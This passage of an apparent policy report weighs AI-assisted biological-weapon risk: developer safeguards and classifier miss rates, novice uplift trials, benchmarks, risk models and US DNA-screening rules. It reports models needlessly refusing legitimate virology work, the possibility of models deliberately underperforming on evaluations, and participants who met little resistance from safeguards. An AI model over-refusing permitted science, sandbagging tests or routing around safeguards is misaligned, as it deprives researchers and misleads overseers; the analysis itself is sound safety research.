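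Developers then train the model to refuse some requests. OpenAI sorts biological content into three categories. The model should refuse any request for help with weapons, and it should not give detailed, practical help with high-risk "dual-use" work, which could serve either medicine or an attacker. It can explain low-risk subjects in general terms. On difficult prompts written by testers with relevant PhDs, ChatGPT agent gave a safe answer 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the earlier o4-mini.

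Separate AI systems called classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to detect whether a conversation concerns biology, and a slower one that reasons about the content to determine whether the user may see the response. They check all ChatGPT agent traffic, including information exchanged with outside software. OpenAI published their recall (the share of relevant content they catch) and precision (the share of their flags that are correct).

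| OpenAI classifier | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Is this about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Is this dangerous? (difficult examples) | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Layers help because an attacker has to get past all of them. The two classifiers together would catch about 0.96 × 0.838 ≈ 80% of dangerous content. If the model's training fails on 12.1% of difficult prompts and the classifiers miss 20% of those failures, about

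12.1% × 20% ≈ 2.4%

would get through. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI used different test sets for each layer and the layers probably tend to fail on the same hard cases.

Anthropic's version is called Constitutional Classifiers. The company writes a "constitution" describing prohibited, borderline and acceptable uses, has AI generate examples of each, and trains the classifiers on them. The classifiers can stop a response while the model is writing it. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic called the extra computation they require "moderate" but gave no figure in its ASL-3 report.

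Some misuse is visible only over time, so both companies also monitor accounts. OpenAI combines automated checks with human review, bans people who try to create a biological threat, looks for banned users who return, and may notify the police in extreme cases. To test this system, OpenAI ran two days of its testers' conversations through it without special treatment, and reviewers banned every tester who had been active. Both companies also pay outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI's most recent competition offered up to $50,000, according to the Congressional Research Service.

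These safeguards don't help if someone steals the model's weights. *Activating ASL3 protections* lists some of the more than 100 security controls that Anthropic introduced. An employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, this gives the security team time to notice a theft. For example, copying a two-terabyte model at one megabyte a second (both invented figures) would take about 23 days.

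About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related jobs in May 2025. The company aimed to stop criminals, terrorists and ordinary insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. That fits a threshold based on how much the model helps novices, since a capable state would gain less from it.

### Newer models and other developers

Within a year, a capability that had justified special announcements became part of ordinary products, and the precautionary label became routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* treats the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* does the same for two models released in August 2026, including one intended for free users.

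The evidence of what models can do has also become stronger. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests run before OpenAI gave the model to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. It scored about 54% on the VCT and 68% on a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, nine points more than GPT-5.5. SecureBio's scientists found that it gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, though it still needed human judgement. OpenAI's 2023 reasoning for releasing models that helped experts is harder to defend when the model outscores experts on tests of their knowledge.

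Anthropic's results moved in the same direction. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the model scored 57.4% on the VCT, up from 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a virology uplift trial, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors each, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. Claude's users were making fewer of the errors that had reassured testers in 2025, but still made several each.

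Amazon got a more reassuring result with a more elaborate method. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited people who, for the biological scenarios, had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned an attack with only the internet, another had a model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The design separates help with creating a plan from help with correcting one, because a model might be good only at the latter.

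Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although the model sometimes gave expert-level instructions in other fields. This finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's trial, because the two companies tested different models, recruited different people and set different standards of success. Nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models.

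xAI has relied on a simpler rule. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a policy of refusing requests that show "clear intent" to cause severe harm, with further emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons. xAI put the policy in the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and found that this greatly reduced harmful answers. OpenAI's categories depend mainly on the content of the answer, which seems safer for biology because a careful attacker will not announce an intention. By April 2026 xAI was also assessing CBRN abilities under a framework of its own, as set out in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Meta had published a framework by early 2025, and it too has cited SecureBio's tests.

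Developers keep revising their frameworks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions issued since May 2024. The latest, from April 2026, adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in some fields, according to Google DeepMind (2025), a page the company has since updated. The Congressional Research Service reported that in May 2026 OpenAI published a governance framework covering CBRN risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was still using to classify models that August.

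### Researchers who get refused

The main objection to these safeguards is that they block legitimate science. OpenAI's high-risk category includes work that could lead to vaccines and treatments, since much of it involves growing or modifying viruses. By default, OpenAI's models give the public general explanations of such experiments but no detailed troubleshooting. A virologist can therefore lose the kind of help that the VCT shows models are good at giving.

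False alarms add to the problem. OpenAI's 64.7% precision was measured on difficult examples, and precision in daily use depends on how rare dangerous requests are. Suppose 1,000 out of a million biology conversations are dangerous, and a classifier catches 84% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 840 conversations and wrongly flag 9,990, or about 12 false alarms for every correct flag. The 1% is invented, but even a good classifier will mostly flag harmless conversations when dangerous ones are very rare.

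OpenAI and Anthropic accept that their safeguards block some safe uses. OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous content at the expense of blocking some of these uses, and its expert testers reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent was needlessly cautious. Anthropic said that its classifiers block only a narrow range of content, that it had significantly reduced false alarms, and that it would use customers' complaints to reduce them further.

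Their other answer is vetted access. Anthropic exempts approved organisations from some of its classifiers after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules. In July 2025 OpenAI was building a similar programme for fields such as biodefence, in which approved users would get detailed answers on dual-use work but no help with weapons. This is a sensible compromise for a large institute but probably less useful to a small laboratory or a student, especially as Anthropic requires an established relationship with the organisation.

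Test results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that ordinary biology questions are no longer the main difficulty for safeguards. When SecureBio tested the model after its limited release, it properly answered 99% of safe prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best-performing models refused more than 90%. The organisations with access at that stage were already trusted, so these figures may not apply to the version that OpenAI later released to the public. They also exclude dual-use questions that fall between safe and high-risk, where refusals are most likely to hinder scientists and answers are most likely to help attackers.

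## 2025 to 2026: Trials with beginners and the dispute over who could attack

When Anthropic and OpenAI turned on their stronger safeguards, nobody had shown whether a beginner with a chatbot could get more done in a laboratory than a beginner with a search engine. The two main trials used similar models from 2025 but reached very different results. One had people work in a laboratory for eight weeks, and the other gave them biology problems to solve on a computer.

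### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the largest laboratory trial of novices up to that point, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological science. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to have only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that usually block dangerous answers. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

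Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

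| Outcome | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Finished the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, the three core tasks, but so few people finished them that the difference means little. A rough 95% confidence interval for it, in percentage points, is

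−1.4 ± 1.96 × √(5.2 × 94.8 ÷ 77 + 6.6 × 93.4 ÷ 76) ≈ −1.4 ± 7.5

or about −9 to +6. An improvement of six points would have nearly doubled the internet-only group's success rate, and this trial can't rule it out. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

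AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. People who had it finished that task about six days sooner, and among those who attended nearly every session, the difference in success was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but the steps aren't independent, since the same people took part in many of them and someone who fails early can't reach the later ones.

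The models of mid-2025 probably gave beginners modest help, and possibly none. Two funders, one of them an industry body for AI developers, each had a seat on the trial's advisory board. They had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance, which would have made it hard for anyone to steer the result.

### The computer-based trial

The effect was much larger in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Scale AI or SecureBio. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically each did one longer task, either with AI or without it.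 Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks, and those with AI could consult several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. Zhang and colleagues described this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, to about 3.4 times the rate without AI (17 ÷ 5). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while expert virologists had scored about 22%. On a test of molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices 25.3%.

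AI showed no benefit on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem on which people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants had much less to look for. The result is also shaky because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

The trial's weakest claim is that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" misuse. Zhang and colleagues drew this conclusion because 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. But someone who asks an ordinary laboratory question may never trigger a safeguard, or may trigger one and not write it down. The small number of participants is also a problem. Ten participants answered nearly all the shorter questions, and some participants had experience testing AI models, which few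 novices would have.

UK AISI's study of written virology protocols, described in the first section, found a similarly large effect. UK AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. The laboratory trial is consistent with that finding, since four people with AI finished all the core tasks, but it suggests that AI did not make such success much more common.

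### Why the two trials gave different answers

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because the relative uplift in the computer-based trial was about 3.4, above the top of the range for a typical laboratory task (2.62).

The main difference is what participants had to produce. The test questions required written answers, which a model could supply in full, and people often made the models' answers worse. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49%, nearly twice as much as novices with AI. Laboratory participants could not hand the work to a model in this way because a person had to carry out every step.

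Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues read the chat logs and found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Participants did badly at assembling DNA because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a trained biologist might have noticed. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were right about as often.

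How people used AI probably contributed. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though newer models are good at recognising problems in photographs. Heavy users did no better than light users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

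Time may be another reason. Much of a chatbot's advantage is finding and explaining information quickly, which helps a lot when someone has only a few hours, but a person with eight weeks and a search engine can catch up. The long virology problem fits this explanation, since AI stopped helping once everyone had the right paper, but it is only one task and a flawed one.

### What such trials can establish

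For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run human uplift studies on biology and other subjects. (Hong was a co-author, so this is partly a view from inside the field.) They concluded that a trial estimates the effect of one model on one group of people doing one task at one time. Officials and companies usually want to know something broader, such as what will happen over several years after a release as people get better at using AI.

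Several problems the interviewees described occurred in the two trials above. Models can change during a study, and both research teams gave participants newer models partway through. People in the comparison group may secretly use AI. Four of the 76 in the laboratory trial's internet-only group admitted using it occasionally, though excluding them did not change any conclusion. Participants always know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try.

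A finding of no uplift is especially easy to overgeneralize. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers have to pick a single route to a weapon to study anything, so finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. The word "uplift" can also mislead, because it implies that AI helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label for that reason.

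*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a paper on a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposed giving up on statistical tests altogether. It argued that regulators don't currently face a single "go/no-go" decision, so a detailed description of how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful than a test of whether uplift occurred. This is partly right, since the most informative part of the laboratory trial is arguably its account of where participants went wrong. But a developer with a capability threshold does face something close to a yes-or-no decision, and needs some idea of how large the effect is.

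Trial results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published nearly eight months after their trial began. Four months later, GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better on the Virology Capabilities Test than o3, one of the models their participants had used. Models that make fewer mistakes about DNA sequences could help with the task that went worst in 2025. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

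### The criticism of benchmarks

Because trials are slow, developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that software can mark. In June 2025 Epoch AI calculated that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public benchmarks were saturated: models scored so high that the results barely distinguished them.

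Epoch AI argued that a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, because the tests leave out so much of the real work. Some of the questions are also artificial. In one common benchmark, the model has to find an error inserted into a published protocol, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

Epoch AI thought the Virology Capabilities Test was better because it covers some tacit knowledge. It considered the test unsaturated while Anthropic was calling it saturated. The two were probably using the word differently, since Anthropic was pointing out that its models had already beaten the experts, and a model can do that while still getting most of the questions wrong.

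Developers also run other kinds of evaluation, but Epoch AI found that they published too little about them for outsiders to know what they measured. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, but publishing the range of possible scores probably wouldn't help a terrorist. Still, Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its stronger protections in 2025, because the tests at least made the danger plausible.

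SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends benchmarks mainly for their low cost. Developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A laboratory trial large enough to be convincing costs millions, so researchers might repeat one every year but not for every model release. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube experiments in drug development, which are less convincing than trials on patients but much cheaper.

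SecureBio makes such tests, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about cost is hard to dispute. Its other main argument, that a poor score can rule out a danger, is less useful now because the leading models no longer score poorly on the older tests. The argument still holds for weaker models and for new, harder tests, provided that testers have drawn out the model's full ability and the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

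The most promising suggestion is to combine the two methods. SecureBio proposes finding "correlates of uplift", which are benchmark questions that predict how much a model helps people in a real laboratory. If participants in a trial failed because a model recommended the wrong materials, researchers could write questions about choosing materials and test every new model on them. The results of a few expensive trials could then help researchers interpret many cheap tests. This would take a lot of work, and a better score on those questions still wouldn't guarantee that a beginner would succeed.

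### Tacit knowledge and the record of past attacks

Many sceptics believe that a lack of hands-on skill, materials and organisation prevents biological attacks far more than a lack of information does. The historical record supports this view. State programmes employed large numbers of specialists over many years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. According to a review cited in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the policy institute GovAI, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. The deadliest case, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed five.

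An attacker would also need a laboratory, and Epoch AI quotes virologists who say that the necessary ones are expensive and hard to acquire "without being noticed". Participants in the laboratory trial had much less to do than an attacker starting from nothing. They had a stocked laboratory, no need for secrecy and simplified tasks that they did not have to combine into one project, yet only 9 of the 153 finished the core sequence.

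Because of doubts like these, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, recommends that policymakers first establish precise threat models and rigorous tests with clear controls. It also recommends that they focus on specific stages of the process instead of all general-purpose AI models.

Brent and McKelvey argue that people overrate tacit knowledge, and that safety assessments that rely on it create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. They also examined past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they concluded that the elements of success in a technical project can largely be put into words, so a language model can teach them. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged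 the guidance accurate.

One of those three models, Llama 3.1 405B, is open-weight, so if Brent and McKelvey are right, nobody can withdraw the guidance it gives. But no novice tried to follow that guidance, and the laboratory trial showed that people can fall far short even with newer models. The bomb-maker is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and making explosives doesn't involve keeping a pathogen alive.

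The laboratory trial gives each side some support. Among people with only the internet, 55% managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells uncontaminated and judge their health by eye. That result counts against the view that beginners can't pick up such skills without a teacher. Far more people failed to assemble DNA, and much of their trouble came from wrong information, which better models could correct. But the popularity of YouTube suggests that text alone conveys some skills poorly.

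The trial may also understate what a determined person could do. Participants were paid by the hour, had eight weeks, and could not study the tasks at home. An attacker could spend a year on the work and would have a stronger motive.

The small number of successful attacks in the historical record is also not good evidence that attacks are difficult, because the number of attempts is unknown. Few people seem to have tried, and public databases miss plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, while some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

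On balance, the claim that skills can't be learned without a teacher looks weaker than it did before 2025, but the whole project still looks very hard for one untrained person.

### Trained people and biological AI tools

Some researchers worry less about beginners than about people who already have most of the skills. SecureBio expects that the first person to carry out an AI-assisted attack will probably be someone who was "almost capable" without AI and got a little help from it. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was a professional anthrax researcher. A trained person can spot a wrong DNA sequence, ask better questions and use the output of a biological AI tool. Most participants in the laboratory trial could do none of these things.

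The evidence on trained people is thin but mostly suggests some uplift. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, though the experts also had a version that never refused. SecureBio's scientists found in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help. Neither of the trials above tested trained biologists in a laboratory, which is a serious gap if trained people are the main danger.

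AI agents could let more people use biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped pay for the laboratory trial, published a brief on this, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The brief cites evaluations in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools, at least for initial tasks. The Forum also warns that agents may help people imitate a restricted tool using public papers and software, or restore abilities that its makers had filtered out. UK AISI's test of coding agents, described earlier, supports this for simple tools but not for complex ones.

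One objection is that AI adds little to what a capable person can already do. Righetti cites an assessment that put a novice's chance of recreating a pandemic pathogen at no more than 5%, and a highly skilled individual's at 55% to 75%. If that is right, AI can't raise the skilled person's chance much further. He therefore focused on people who probably could not succeed today.

That addresses only part of the concern about biological AI tools, because a tool could help an expert make something more harmful without making the expert more likely to succeed. Nobody has shown that a tool can design a more dangerous human virus, but in 2025 researchers used AI models to design working viruses that infect bacteria, which suggests that this could change.

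### From a test result to expected deaths

Righetti has tried to combine these arguments in one calculation. It covers only lone attackers and very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic, and leaves out anthrax, states and larger organisations. Righetti considers what would happen if AI became both a "lab coach" and an "ops coach". The lab coach would raise the share of people with a science or engineering degree who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The ops coach would help them write attack plans that judges rate 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's 2024 exercise.

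The table gives Righetti's inputs, with arrows where he expects AI to change them. The last row multiplies the rows above it.

| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people with enough resources | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share who would get past the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
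| Number who would try each year, per million able to | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

(Righetti labels the third input as the share who would still be caught or stopped, but his results come out only if it is the share who get through.)

Adding up the last row gives 0.0081 attacks a year now and 0.0568 with the two coaches. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, which he defines as at least 10,000 deaths:

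now: 0.0081 × 20% ≈ 0.16% a year

with AI: 0.0568 × 20% ≈ 1.1% a year

His own estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic are 0.15% now and 1.05% with AI. He assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, so multiplying gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year now and 28,000 with AI. His published totals are half that, 2,000 and 14,000, probably because he ran simulations that drew each input from a wide and lopsided range. Either way, the risk rises about sevenfold.

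The calculation also shows why the choice of threat model matters. In the present-day version, the 150,000 PhDs account for about three quarters of the expected attacks, despite being a tiny fraction of the people in the model. With the two coaches, science and engineering graduates account for 60%.

Almost half of the increase in annual risk depends on the assumption that graduates and other people become twice as willing to try to make a virus once success looks more likely. If AI raised the share of people able to make one but nobody became more willing to try, the risk would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The assumption is plausible, since few people would spend a year on something with a 1% chance of working, but no test of an AI model can confirm it.

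Willingness is the assumption that most affects the estimated chance of an attack. Righetti's range for the PhDs is 0.03 to 3 per million a year. If all the willingness rates were ten times higher, the risk would be ten times higher, regardless of what the models could do. The number of deaths in an epidemic is about as uncertain (100,000 to 10 million), but he could use records of natural epidemics to estimate it. He counts willingness among the inputs with the weakest evidence, and notes that government agencies with private information may be able to estimate it better.

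Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) reviewed the calculation. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. They had read Righetti's draft first, and his numbers may have influenced theirs, so their estimates aren't strong confirmation of his. Individual answers varied so much that some participants' ranges did not overlap.

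The models of 2025 had probably not reached Righetti's threshold, a lab coach that adds 10 percentage points. In the laboratory trial, on which he was a senior author, the rough confidence interval ran from −9 to +6 points. The comparison is imperfect because he specified a complete three-month project, while the trial used separate, simplified tasks. For the core tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.32 times as likely, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. If AI raised everyone's ability by that much and changed nothing else, the annual risk in Righetti's model would rise from 0.16% to 0.21%, or to 0.38% at the top of the range.

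A more dangerous virus would raise expected deaths more than extra attackers would. In a further scenario, AI or other technology also helps someone discover a virus comparable to the one that caused COVID-19. Righetti raises the deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million and the chance of an epidemic from 20% to 30%. Expected deaths then rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, a larger increase than the two coaches caused. This supports concern about biological AI tools only if such a discovery is possible, and his evidence is weakest on that point.

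### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest official attempt to weigh this evidence. About 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It came out in early February 2026, about two weeks before the results of the laboratory trial, so it could not take them into account.

According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia summary, the experts found that leading models matched or beat specialists on tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They cited o3, which outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. They also noted the stronger safeguards that leading developers had adopted in 2025. Hong and colleagues cite the same report to support their statement that whether these capabilities carry over to a physical laboratory "remains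 understudied".

The report's most striking figures concern biological AI tools. Of the highest-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Only 3% of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguards at all. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by a British policy institute, gives the same numbers. Multiplying the first two gives

0.23 × 0.615 ≈ 14%

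so about one in seven of the best tools was both open to everyone and highly open to misuse.

The 61.5% probably describes a small group (8 out of 13 would give that figure), so moving one or two tools into a different category would change it noticeably. The 3% covers all the surveyed tools, many of which may need no safeguards because they are of little use to an attacker. The share of high-risk tools that have safeguards would be more useful, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

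Even with those caveats, the protections are poorly matched to one of the main threat models. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI turned on in 2025 mostly cover their own chatbots, so they don't affect a trained biologist who runs an open-source tool on a private computer.

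## 2025 to 2026: Rules on DNA orders, risky research and AI developers

An attacker who avoids the safeguards on commercial chatbots still needs physical material. Most of the federal rules the United States has written since 2025 apply at that later stage. They cover government-funded scientists and, through them, the companies that sell DNA. The laws that put duties on AI developers come from the European Union, California and New York.

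### Executive Order 14292 and the AI Action Plan

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025. It mainly concerned "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The order cut off federal money for dangerous work of this kind in countries such as China and suspended it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its first instructions two days later and another notice in June on ending or suspending projects, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The order seems to have been prompted more by the argument over the origins of COVID-19 than by any test of an AI model.

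Trump's order also reopened the rules on synthesis screening. Under a Biden administration framework from April 2024, summarised in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screened orders. The framework took effect on 29 April 2025, according to Rutgers University. Six days later, the order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace it with something "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". The replacement took 18 months, which left laboratories unsure what they would have to do.

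In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", a passage quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). It recommended that every institution with federal research funding use only DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. It also wanted suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and CAISI to build and update tests of AI models for national-security risks. The plan had no legal force, and its biosecurity section included no actions for AI developers to take.

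### The policy on high-risk research

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, is the first of the two policies that the order called for. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and for life-science research involving countries or organisations "of concern". The policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven results, including making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, and the work must also be capable of seriously harming society.

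Earlier policies relied on lists of agents. A list can't include an organism nobody has designed yet, so a definition based on results is better suited to AI-designed biology. But such a definition requires scientists to predict what their experiments might produce.

The policy applies to scientists who receive or apply for federal life-science funding, the institutions that receive it, and the agencies that award it. Before applying, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. A designated official at the institution certifies the application. If the project might qualify, a committee of at least five experts at the institution assesses its risks and benefits, and a single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. A scientist whose funded work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop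 immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The national body may also randomly audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and the funding agency is supposed to check every answer.

Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly obtained money with a false statement, so a $2 million grant could cost an institution $6 million plus penalties.

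The policy mostly exempts purely computational work. For example, it doesn't prohibit a university team from using an AI tool to design an altered virus, even a new one, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. If the team then asks for money to make the virus, all the rules above apply. The White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

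This line is reasonable if making the agent is the hard part. Banning software that might design something harmful would also restrict a lot of ordinary medical research. But a team could publish a dangerous design, and someone without federal funding could then try to make it. The policy "strongly" encourages privately funded institutions to adopt similar oversight but doesn't require it, and it acknowledges that stopping such research nationwide would take a new law.

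The policy was not fully in operation by early December 2026. Institutions have until 16 January 2027, 180 days after the policy's date, to set up their committees, and agencies have until the same day to add the penalties to their grants and contracts. The May 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists.

### The policy on DNA orders

The White House released the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. (DNA and RNA are nucleic acids.) The policy came 15 months after the order's deadline, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

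The policy directly binds recipients of federal life-science funding, including those who receive it through another institution. They will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved "Adherent Suppliers". A supplier that wants their business has to do four things:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA) through a screening system that NIST has verified
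- check who the customer is
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine lets a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. It may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The biggest change from 2024 is that the government will verify suppliers' screening. Suppliers used to vouch mainly for themselves, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance. Now NIST will set standards, verify the screening systems, red-team the suppliers and maintain the list of sequences that screening should flag. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

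The penalties resemble those in the July policy. A violation can bring immediate loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility, and liability under the False Claims Act. NTI notes that one scientist's violation can count against a whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy.

These duties apply to ordering a sequence, not to designing it on a computer. The Congressional Research Service says that suppliers and their customers are responsible for complying, and "not necessarily" the developers of biological design tools or of the AI models that support them. An AI company that bought DNA with a federal grant would have duties as a customer, but one that only sold access to a chatbot would have none, even if the chatbot had helped design the sequence.

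The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it should be in full force by about 11 October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* story. Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the 2023 MIT exercise, also welcomed it but found some of the wording vague.

The main weakness is that the rules do not cover customers without federal money, which was also true of the plans in Executive Order 14110. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The rules for machines apply only to new ones. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that laboratories already have many older machines, and that makers are encouraged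 but not required to buy them back.

NIST also has a lot to do in under a year, and its duties depend on available funding. A House bill, H.R. 3029, would authorise $5 million a year from 2026 to 2030 for NIST's work on screening standards, according to Congress.wiki's summary. That isn't much if NIST also has to test every screening system and keep red-teaming suppliers.

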